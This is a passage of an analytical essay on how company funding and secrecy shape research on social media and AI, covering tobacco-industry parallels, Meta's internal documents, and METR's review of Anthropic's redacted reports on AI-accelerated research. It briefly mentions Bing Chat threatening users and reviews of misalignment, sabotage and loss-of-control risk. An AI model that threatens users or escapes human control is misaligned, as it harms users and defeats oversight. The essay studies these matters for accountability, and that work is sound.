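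This is what one would expect if companies preferred research on harm caused by users to research on harm caused by the product. The misinformation papers received, on average, about half as many citations as the platform papers, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two groups had similar citation totals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether company money changed what scientists studied or went to scientists who already studied those topics, which would be industrial selection. Much of the platform research concerns the structure of networks, and some of it may not need a company's help, which could also explain the pattern. Companies also have a great deal to lose from research on mental health, yet the study found no shortage of company ties there. The study compared only topics, so nobody yet knows whether authors with company ties reached conclusions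 more favorable to companies than other authors did on the same question.

The study probably undercounts ties overall. It covers four companies, not including TikTok's owner, and it could not detect shareholdings, most consulting or unpublished gifts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also don't know whether less prominent journals would show similar results. The 49 and 80 per cent figures are even less safe to apply to AI. Social media researchers often need data that only the platform holds, whereas many AI researchers can download a model and study it without asking anyone. AI researchers also publish mainly at conferences, which have different disclosure rules.

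ERR Novaator's *Pea kolmandik ühismeediauuringuid on varjatult seotud tehnoloogiafirmadega*, an Estonian report based on a story in *Science*, says the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden called the extent of the hidden ties shocking and unacceptable. He added that the ties need not have been hidden maliciously, because social scientists are less used to declaring interests than medical researchers are. Cailin O'Connor, who worked on the study and had earlier helped build the model of selective sharing, said she could understand individual lapses but not the pattern.

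The researchers declared that Google and Meta had paid for two of them to stay at conferences, and that Microsoft had given money and computing credits to a research centre to which both belong. Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit all the social media research they have published and correct papers that broke their rules, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). His group has not released its data or code, because they would identify individuals, so outsiders cannot check how it classified a particular author. Unless authors disclose their ties themselves, a journal that wants to correct its record will have to repeat the search.

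## Where does the tobacco comparison hold, and where does it fail?

A count of company ties can't show what the companies want from the money, or whether they get it. Abdalla and Abdalla identified four aims behind the tobacco industry's funding of universities: looking socially responsible, influencing universities' decisions, influencing what scientists study, and finding academics who would take the industry's side. For each aim, they looked for technology companies doing something similar.

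### The four aims

Tobacco companies used research grants to improve their image. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council for Tobacco Research had supported. Abdalla and Abdalla compare this with the Partnership on AI, which they think improved its corporate founders' reputations by associating them with non-profit members. Access Now, a human rights group, left the partnership in 2020, saying it had not changed the companies' attitudes. Abdalla and Abdalla also compare the tobacco companies' "Frank Statement" with the 2018 testimony to Congress in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, promised that independent academics would study social media's role in elections. This comparison is looser, because Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook had done too little to prevent harm, while the tobacco companies said nobody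 had proved that smoking caused any.

The evidence about universities' decisions is thin. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The nearest equivalent Abdalla and Abdalla found is the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that gets about a third of its money from industry and has said little about the ethical problems its funders cause. They admit it may have other reasons for this.

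Tobacco companies tried to steer research questions by paying for studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Abdalla and Abdalla mostly infer that technology companies' money steers research too, arguing that professors who need grants will drift towards questions that funders like. They have more direct evidence that companies look for friendly academics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. A former employee of Google's policy department said that he had used a professor to influence policy, which resembles Project Whitecoat but is only one person's account.

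Abdalla and Abdalla knew the tobacco companies' intentions only because lawsuits had exposed internal documents. In 2021 they had nothing comparable for technology companies, so they did not claim that those companies meant to distort research. They accepted that most people think the technology industry has done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy.

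### Choosing tobacco for the reaction it provokes

Abdalla and Abdalla also chose tobacco because of how early readers responded to their paper. Those readers became defensive, could not see how funding might sway research, and trusted peer review to catch any problem. They found that readers engaged more critically once the tobacco comparison had given them a "negative gut reaction" to conflicts of interest.

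Part of this is a fair argument. Medical journals had peer review too, and many still decided to refuse tobacco money, so anyone who thinks peer review is enough to protect computer science should be able to explain why it was not enough there. That argument does not depend on disgust at tobacco funding. People feel that disgust largely because they know that cigarettes kill and that the companies lied about it, and Abdalla and Abdalla conceded that they could not show either thing about technology. The disgust therefore makes readers more confident in the comparison than the evidence justifies.

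ASH, a British anti-smoking charity, grants in *why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* that the comparison has "shock value", and notes that tobacco kills nearly two thirds of long-term users. Companies with different products can still use similar tactics, and ASH says that the politician Wes Streeting, whose remarks on the subject had made headlines, was comparing the companies' tactics.

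The drug industry would have been a better comparison. Its products do a lot of good and its scientists are mostly honest, but company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product somewhat more often than independent ones do. Medicine has also tried remedies, such as registering trials in advance. But Abdalla and Abdalla wanted to alarm readers, and a comparison with the drug industry would probably have alarmed them less.

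### What the Meta documents add

Lawsuits have since exposed internal papers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. States and school districts sued Meta in a federal court in California over harm to young users. Meta withheld many documents, claiming they were confidential exchanges with its lawyers. The judge criticised those claims, and in October 2026 Meta agreed to let an independent examiner review potentially thousands of the documents again (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master*). Several of the documents became public that month.

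Most of the coverage was about Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to rising depression and anxiety among teenagers. Atkins (2026) reported in *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* that Meta had a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him. In *Meta’s Jonathan Haidt ‘smear campaign’ is Big Tech overreach*, Auerbach (2026) quotes a research vice-president who apparently said of academics, "Can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them?"

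The Meta notes are alarming, but they are weak evidence of a campaign. *Meta discussed a way to turn academics against psychologist Haidt*, a UA.News summary of a report in The Verge, says the notes may record early ideas and that nobody knows whether Meta acted on them. Meta did not immediately comment. Somebody at the company hoped "Gellman" would write a take-down, presumably meaning the statistician Andrew Gelman. Gelman says nobody from Meta contacted him about Haidt, according to Heer (2026) in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*.

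Cailin O'Connor, who worked on Bak-Coleman's studies of industry influence, was more worried about documents that got less attention. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Meta researchers who complained that the company's lawyers were trying to "block or redesign" their joint study with the University of Chicago on young people's emotional lives. The researchers understood that the lawyers would not approve any study that followed people over time, and asked whether they would accept one that asked only about positive outcomes.

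*It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) also describes a plan to propose a study of youth mental health to the US National Academies of Sciences, so that Meta could "get credit" for the study and "greatly shape" its questions. If that failed, Meta would work with another group and make sure nobody evaluated features of its products.

These exchanges are closer to the tobacco record, because they show lawyers deciding what scientists may ask about a possible harm, as the tobacco companies' lawyers did. But O'Connor quotes mostly the researchers' side, and a plan to shape the National Academies' questions does not show that the Academies let Meta do it. Judge Kessler ruled on the tobacco companies' intentions only after a long trial, whereas Meta settled its largest case a week into the trial, agreeing in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to 47 states (CBS News, *Meta settles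 social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion*). Meta denies wrongdoing, and New Mexico had already won a separate trial against it (Common Dreams, *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*).

The documents have also hurt people who had nothing to do with them. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has criticised Haidt's conclusions, felt obliged to deny that Meta had paid her, and the technology researcher danah boyd made the same denial. In a passage quoted in Heer's *‘No One Paid Me to Disagree With Jonathan Haidt’* (2026), boyd complains that people now see every researcher as either opposed to the technology companies or "in their pockets". When people react to technology companies as they did to tobacco companies, suspicion spreads easily to anyone whose conclusions happen to suit a company.

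### Findings that stayed inside the company

In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people gave up Facebook or Instagram. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to a court filing described in The Straits Times' *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. The filing says Meta then ended the study. One employee worried that keeping quiet would look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves". Meta's spokesman said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed.

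The method has an obvious weakness, which is that people know they have left Facebook. If they have heard that it makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better and say so. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued in 2025 that experiments like this tend instead to understate the harm, because harm that builds up over years won't disappear in a week or two. A longer study could have helped to settle the matter, but Meta's researchers thought its lawyers would never approve one. Meta could also have published the result along with its doubts. The allegation comes from lawyers suing the company, who naturally chose the passages that help their clients.

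Some of the missing evidence was never collected. In 2018, Facebook employees proposed that outside researchers help with a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use. Duffy (2026), in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*, reports that the audit never took place. But Meta says that other research led to tools for parents and safer default settings for teenagers.

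Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that he favored keeping such work private because he had seen, after a famous leak, how easily user research could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" by outsiders. His argument is self-serving, but companies do have an incentive to keep this research private or avoid doing it, because studying the harm they may be doing creates evidence that can leak or help the people suing them. Tobacco lawyers understood this too. So it would be unwise to rely on companies to discover the harm their own products do, even if most of their researchers want to.

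### Harms, benefits and convenient true results

The harm from smoking was unusually easy to establish once people studied it, because lung cancer was rare among non-smokers and researchers agreed on what counted as a case. Independent researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. AI's overall effect is harder still to judge, because the same model may help a doctor, a fraudster and a student avoiding homework.

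Social media and AI are also useful, which weakens the case for treating technology companies as governments treat tobacco companies under Article 5.3. But their usefulness makes selective publication easier. Tobacco had few benefits to report, so tobacco companies had to dispute the evidence against it. A technology company can publish true results about the good its products do. Meta's researchers have published papers that credit Facebook with helping people to grieve, live longer and vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each paper may be correct, but object that together they give a misleading picture.

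They also suspect a double standard in the statistics. In an experiment on the 2020 US election, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. If leaving had no effect, a result at least that large would arise by chance only 1.5 per cent of the time, well below the usual limit of 5 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested, the figure rose to 7.6 per cent, and they called the result not significant. An earlier Meta study of well-being had accepted anything under 10 per cent as evidence of a benefit. However, such adjustments are good practice when a study tests many outcomes, and academics from outside Meta led the election research, so the criticism applies better to the lax standard in the well-being study.

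### Who holds the data

Technology is harder to study independently than tobacco was. Doll and Hill could interview hospital patients without a tobacco company's permission, and any laboratory could buy cigarettes and test the tar on mice. Bak-Coleman and colleagues ask readers to imagine that only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had good legal reasons to keep it private. Technology companies' own scientists usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish.

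Outsiders therefore often cannot judge even the studies that companies publish. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. But hate speech was falling on every platform at the time, and nobody outside can tell whether Facebook had first tried other measures that failed. Data that a company shares may also be wrong. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to misinformation researchers left out about half of its American users, after an academic noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published.

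Social media platforms gave researchers much wider access to data in the mid-2010s than they do now. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spreads on Facebook, the next year. Privacy is a reason for some caution, since the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data from an academic who had collected it through an app. But privacy does not explain restrictions on posts that are already public.

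AI researchers depend on companies in a different way. Anyone can download an open model or pay to query a closed one, so outsiders can test for biased answers or dangerous advice without a company's cooperation. But they need that cooperation to see how people use the most popular models, such as how many rely on a chatbot for companionship or give it work a colleague used to do. Abdalla and Abdalla claim that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies grant access. That is too strong for studies of the models themselves, but about right for studies of their effects on people.

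### The evidence about AI companies

The Meta documents concern social media, so they are not evidence about AI research, even though Meta also builds AI. There is much less evidence about AI research. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had begun requiring its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain sensitive topics. A manager reviewing a paper on software that recommends content told the researchers to take care to "strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. Abdalla and Abdalla present this as an instruction to Google's scientists generally, but it was a comment on a single paper, made under a general review process.

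That same month Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, left after managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper appeared the following March and became one of the best known in the field, partly because of the dispute.

*WIRED* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company, had told colleagues that its economic research team was under pressure to act as an advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research.

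These accounts describe companies managing their own employees, not secretly recruiting professors to deny a harm that company scientists accepted. AI companies have also publicised some dangers of their products, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, something tobacco companies never did. But a company can warn about dangers that make its products sound powerful and still discourage research on less dramatic ones, such as lost jobs. If the report about OpenAI is right, the company's warnings about misuse don't show how it treats unwelcome findings about employment.

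### Calls for more evidence

A company that can't win a scientific argument can still ask for more research before anyone acts. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that people are now using this tactic to delay rules on AI. They invite readers to match three statements to their speakers, which is hard because the statements are so similar. The speakers are a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, members of Congress opposing a California AI bill in 2024, and a scientist arguing against action on climate change in 1990.

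They add that the existing evidence about AI is skewed, because researchers find it easier to test a model for insults than to measure its effects on a society, and because companies decide which failures to explain. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Those who wait for evidence under these conditions will get whatever is easy to measure and safe for companies to disclose.

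The comparison also involves conflicts of interest. Seventeen experts wrote an article calling for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy, but it did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies. The five included a vice-president of AI research at Meta and the co-founders of several AI firms. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it still did not name them.

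Uncertainty about AI, however, is often real. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already reported that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that Congress already had. Someone who asked for it in January 1954 could have been sincere. Many proposed AI rules concern systems that nobody has built yet, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no past data for checking estimates of such risks. So the guessing game shows that honest and dishonest people may use the same words, but it doesn't show whether a person using them now is honest.

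Casper and colleagues partly accept this and warn against treating everyone who wants more evidence as a single camp. They argue that governments should first adopt rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document risks and report incidents. Such rules are easier to justify under uncertainty than a ban, because they are useful even if the danger proves small. They would still cost money, which would burden small developers most. The seventeen experts had also called for incident reporting and a registry, though without saying what regulators should do about either, so the two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. It is fair to judge people who ask for more evidence by whether they support rules that would collect it.

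### Philanthropies and paid critics

The four aims are not unique to companies. Much of the money for AI safety research has come from Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its staff favour research on catastrophic risks and look for people who take those risks seriously. This is the kind of selection Holman and Bruner described. Researchers who think the risks are exaggerated may find it harder to get funding, and fewer of them may stay in the field.

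An important difference is that a philanthropy, unlike a tobacco company, usually has no product to protect. But some of these donors also had stakes in AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round. These ties are public, whereas readers knew less about most tobacco grants. They are still conflicts of interest, and a study that counted only ties to the fourteen companies on Abdalla and Abdalla's list would miss most of them.

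A company's rivals may also fund criticism of it. In 2017 a non-profit group called the Campaign for Accountability attacked Google for funding academics, and Google pointed out that its opponent Oracle funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla note the irony that Google had accepted their point about funders. But they also rely on the group's work for two of their own examples of Google's influence, without warning readers that the same doubt applies. The examples may well be right, since anyone can check who paid for a paper. It is harder to check whether the money changed the author's mind, so judgements about that need more caution.

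Officials can also pressure researchers. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026), boyd recalls reviewing research on internet safety as a graduate student and finding that predators were a smaller part of the problem than politicians believed. A state attorney general told boyd to find different data.

### Declaring, refusing, pooling and opening up

Declaring interests is the easiest remedy, and it would help readers most where ties are hidden, as in many social media papers. It does not change what companies choose to fund. It can also mislead when nearly everyone in a field has a tie, because readers may learn to ignore the declarations.

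Abdalla and Abdalla prefer to end the financial ties or sharply reduce them. Public health researchers could refuse tobacco money without losing much, because they did not need the industry's help to study smokers. But a social media researcher who refuses to deal with the platforms may lose access to data, and an AI group may lose access to computing power. A strict ban could leave some subjects entirely to companies' own employees.

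Pooled funding separates the sponsor from the scientist, but whether it keeps research independent depends on who controls the fund. The Council for Tobacco Research was also a pooled fund, with a board of distinguished scientists. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution in the United States, gets about half of its core money from the government and half from vehicle makers. Its 2000 reanalysis of two studies that industry had challenged largely confirmed their finding that fine particles shorten lives. An equivalent for AI would need public money and a board that companies did not choose.

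Guaranteed access to data addresses the problem that tobacco researchers never had. Since October 2025, approved researchers studying risks to society have been able to ask regulators for unpublished data from the largest platforms and search engines under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Legislators designed the law for platforms, so much of what AI companies know about how people use their models may fall outside it. Researchers also can't request the results of a study that a company's lawyers stopped. Meta's settlement instead requires an independent auditor to assess how well the new safety features work, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

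Access to companies' data should probably come first, because it makes the other remedies more practical. A university can refuse a company's money much more easily once its researchers no longer need the company's permission to see the data. Access would be less useful without independent funding, because researchers would still need money for the years of work that follow, and companies would readily offer it.

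## How can outsiders tell protective secrecy from self-serving secrecy?

An AI company may withhold a finding to keep a dangerous method from criminals, a useful one from competitors, or an embarrassing result from customers and regulators. Outsiders can't distinguish these motives from the company's silence alone. Asking the company doesn't help much, because a company avoiding blame will also say it is preventing harm. Motives can also be mixed, as they were when OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers.

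### How official secrets multiply

Government secrecy should be easier to judge, since officials follow written rules and make no profit from it. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) examines how the American rules work in practice. Classifiers at the Defense Department had to ask what damage disclosure would do, find out what other countries already knew, and either keep the information secret for less than ten years or justify a longer period. These questions are sensible and similar to the ones Shevlane and Dafoe later asked about scientific papers.

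Officials still classified documents faster than anyone could review them. A document that draws on a secret one inherits its classification. In 2001 about 4,100 officials had the power to make new information secret, and they used it about 260,000 times. Other staff classified nearly 33 million more items because of earlier decisions. In 1995 the National Research Council estimated that the Department of Energy had 280 million pages of secret documents, which its reviewers would have needed 9,000 years to read. Officials can get into trouble for releasing the wrong page but rarely do for classifying too many.

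Secrecy also sheltered bad projects. The Navy spent $2.7 billion on a secret and ultimately unworkable programme to build the A-12 attack aircraft. Galison argues that the nuclear-powered aeroplane and the X-ray laser depended on scientific assumptions that would not have survived open international review. He doesn't compare them with unclassified projects, some of which also waste billions. His explanation is still plausible, because officials who hide a project from an enemy also hide it from the scientists most likely to notice that it can't work. Secrecy that began as protection can therefore end up serving the people who run the project, even if none of them intended it.

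The Department of Energy asked Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, to study the whole classification system, and he found no underlying principles. He looked for some in trade secret law, which matched classification almost point for point. Both kinds of secret must actually be secret, go only to people who need to know, be worth something because others lack them, and be hard for others to work out. The main difference is that classification serves national security and trade secrecy serves profits. Outsiders therefore can't use badges, locked rooms or lists of approved readers to tell why an organisation is keeping a secret.

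### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best recent test of whether a reviewer can help is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speed-up matters for safety because AI that helps to build its successors could leave people less time to notice and fix problems.

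thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and training efficiency, staff surveys, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 people, though the agreed questions left out the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get to, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

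Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. The only evidence readers can see is an index of test scores, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Brinsa notes that other assumptions about how hard the tests are give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

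METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still publish its main conclusions, describe its access, and say which conclusions depended on hidden evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which could be a commercial reason or a safety reason. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give others a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks that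 worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's safety and commercial reasons for removing the passages may both be sincere, and nobody could separate them even by reading what was removed, because a method that speeds up AI research is valuable to a competitor for the same reason that it is dangerous. A more revealing test would be whether Anthropic also removed anything that was embarrassing but of no use to a rival. METR saw everything that Anthropic removed, so it could have judged this, but it recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it.

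One uncomfortable finding did become public. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

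The public sentence was defensible, but someone who read only that version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. The tobacco archives exposed a far wider gap between companies' private and public statements, but only after decades and several lawsuits. METR exposed this gap in about three months because it had read both versions.

It is less clear which findings Anthropic would have wanted to hide. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress that would alarm a regulator.

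### Google DeepMind's stricter review

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher interviewed could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today, which Google researchers published in 2017 and whose design underlies ChatGPT and its competitors.

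Judging by the interviews, the embargo was mainly meant to protect a competitive advantage. The lunar scientists also guarded their data until they were ready to publish, but here an employer imposes the delay. Although six months is a long time in AI, the embargo is temporary.

Other decisions are harder to excuse. According to the newspaper's sources, the company stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rival models. Withholding that result protects only Google, and people choosing between the models could have used it. The company also reportedly blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against OpenAI, which is not a safety reason either.

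A third kind of case involves safety. Someone close to Google DeepMind told the newspaper that the company regularly publishes work on security flaws, after giving the affected company time to repair them. Google DeepMind said it was updating its policies in ways that preserved its teams' ability to publish. The sources were mostly anonymous, and researchers whose papers a company has rejected may be poor judges of why. Still, the cases show that one review process can serve commercial, protective and face-saving purposes, so it makes little sense to ask whether the process as a whole is about safety.

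### Signs that are hard to fake

Outsiders can learn something from how a company withholds a finding, but some signs are much easier to fake than others. To use invented numbers, if nine in ten companies with protective motives would promise to publish eventually, and six in ten with self-serving motives would too, such a promise should move an outsider from even odds to only 3 to 2 in favour of protection. If eight in ten protective companies would let an independent critic read the material, but only one in ten self-serving ones would, allowing that review should move the outsider from even odds to 8 to 1. A promise to publish deserves little weight because it is easy to make whatever the company's motives.

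Outsiders can therefore best judge secrecy by whether someone without a stake has seen the material and is free to disagree in public. The NSABB could provide this check on the bird flu papers because its members had read them in full. The tobacco industry's scientific advisers were a poor check because the companies had chosen them and decided what they saw.

Another fairly good sign of protective secrecy is that the company loses something by it. Anthropic gave up sales when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from most customers, whereas it loses little except some credibility when it hides its research methods from rivals. But a company can profit from being seen to hold something dangerous, so outsiders also need to consider what it gains.

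Someone who keeps a secret to prevent harm will usually still tell the people who can reduce that harm. Dan Kaminsky told the makers of domain-name software about a flaw he had found in it months before he told the public. In the joint cryptography statement of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had promptly informed the government. By contrast, the parents and doctors who might have acted on Meta's research into young users had to wait for lawsuits. This test doesn't work when nobody can fix the problem, or when the only people who could act are regulators the company would rather avoid.

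An end date for secrecy helps if someone other than the secret's holder can enforce it. Google's Project Zero publishes after its deadline whether or not the vendor agrees. A company that sets its own deadline can extend it, and Quist's example of a trade secret, the recipe for Coca-Cola, had lasted more than a century. Some protective secrets shouldn't have a fixed release date, because a method for making a pathogen may be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. For these, a date for independent review would be more reasonable.

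Outsiders can also look at a company's whole record of publication. A single suppressed paper may have been weak or dangerous, but if a company repeatedly publishes the studies in which its product does well and delays the others, safety is an unlikely explanation. Outsiders see only the published papers, so they usually need a leak, a lawsuit or a reviewer to learn what is missing. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a contract that addresses selective publication. Under terms agreed in November 2026, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

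### Reviewers inside the company

Even a reviewer with nearly full access is limited by its contract with the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, and had redacted nothing. That is reassuring about their review but less so about reviews in general, because if a company vetoes the reviews it dislikes, every review the public reads may truthfully report that the company did not interfere.

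Anthropic's newer terms remove the veto. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees now have company equipment, office space and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted information. Evaluators with the lowest of three access levels still need permission to publish. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could say because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets.

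Even METR can't see material covered by legal privilege. Companies have good reasons to want private advice from their lawyers, but tobacco companies ran research through lawyers, and Meta has claimed privilege over many documents about harm to young users. A company could use privilege in the same way to hide a damaging study from its reviewers. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

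Reviewers have interests too. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to KSL. It also needs companies to invite it back. This is a conflict of interest in the sense used throughout, though a milder one than a consultant's fee. It did not stop METR from criticising the August report.

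A reviewer can also check whether a company's redactions are reasonable and tell readers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the full and redacted versions and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about a report from February 2026, did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out its non-public evidence. When a review doesn't address this question, readers could easily mistake approval of the company's conclusions for approval of its secrecy.

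In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, makes the strongest objection to relying on reviewers. Cotra points out that an auditor normally checks a precise claim by an accepted method. AI companies seldom make claims precise enough to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. To develop such methods, many people have to argue over the same evidence, which they can't do if all they have is one team's judgement.

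The acceleration assessment, published six weeks later, supports this. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff did not all agree, so a different team might have reached a different answer from the same files. When evidence is too dangerous to publish, a second reviewer with different sympathies, or a government office with the unredacted text, would partly replace open debate. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

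### Sealed deposits and zero-knowledge proofs

Scientists have long had a way to record a discovery without revealing it. The French Academy of Sciences accepts sealed envelopes, which it dates and stores. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier, sent it a paper on random processes. He died that June, and nobody opened the envelope until 2000. By then, others had independently discovered much of what the paper contained. The deposit secured his credit but didn't help other mathematicians, because nobody had set a date for opening it.

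The modern version is a digital fingerprint, a short code that anyone can calculate from a document but that is practically impossible to turn back into the document. Anthropic published fingerprints of the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Charles Hoskinson used one carelessly and gave away the title of the lattice paper.

A fingerprint proves that a document existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the document is true or that its owner will ever open it. It doesn't prove foresight either, because a company could deposit all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions and later reveal only the correct set. Deposits would be better evidence if an independent registry numbered them and opened every one on schedule. A company could then deposit the plan for a study of its product before starting it, and outsiders would know if the result never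 appeared.

A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further, by letting one person convince another that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Ann says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, Ann could only guess, and she would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting every answer right. Ben is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red. Shafi Goldwasser, who argued against slowing down cryptographic research, helped to invent these proofs in the 1980s.

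In March 2026, Google's quantum researchers estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine, could break the cryptography protecting Bitcoin within minutes. Earlier estimates were about 20 times higher. The researchers withheld their circuit, the sequence of quantum operations, and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had a circuit of the stated size that gave correct answers for the attack's central step on thousands of test inputs. This let owners of cryptocurrency check the warning without giving attackers the method.

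The proof covered the size and accuracy of that circuit, but the number of physical qubits also depended on ordinary engineering assumptions, which readers had to judge for themselves. Within weeks, the security firm Trail of Bits had exploited bugs in Google's checking program to make it accept a false proof of an even better circuit that did not exist. Google fixed the program, and its scientific result was unaffected, but such a proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it.

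Zero-knowledge proofs suit claims that a computer can test. Anthropic could in principle prove that it had correctly calculated an average from a sealed set of test scores, but not that it had included every model or that the tests measured anything important. The proofs also can't show that a company was right to keep its method secret. Google's withheld circuit, for example, would help both thieves and other companies building quantum computers.

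### Whistleblowers and legal duties

All these instruments depend on the company's cooperation, but an employee can act without it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children in virtual reality. The employees said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some kinds of data. Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Protecting privacy is sometimes the real reason, but nobody can test that once the data are gone. Giving a sealed copy to an independent body would have protected the children's privacy and kept the evidence.

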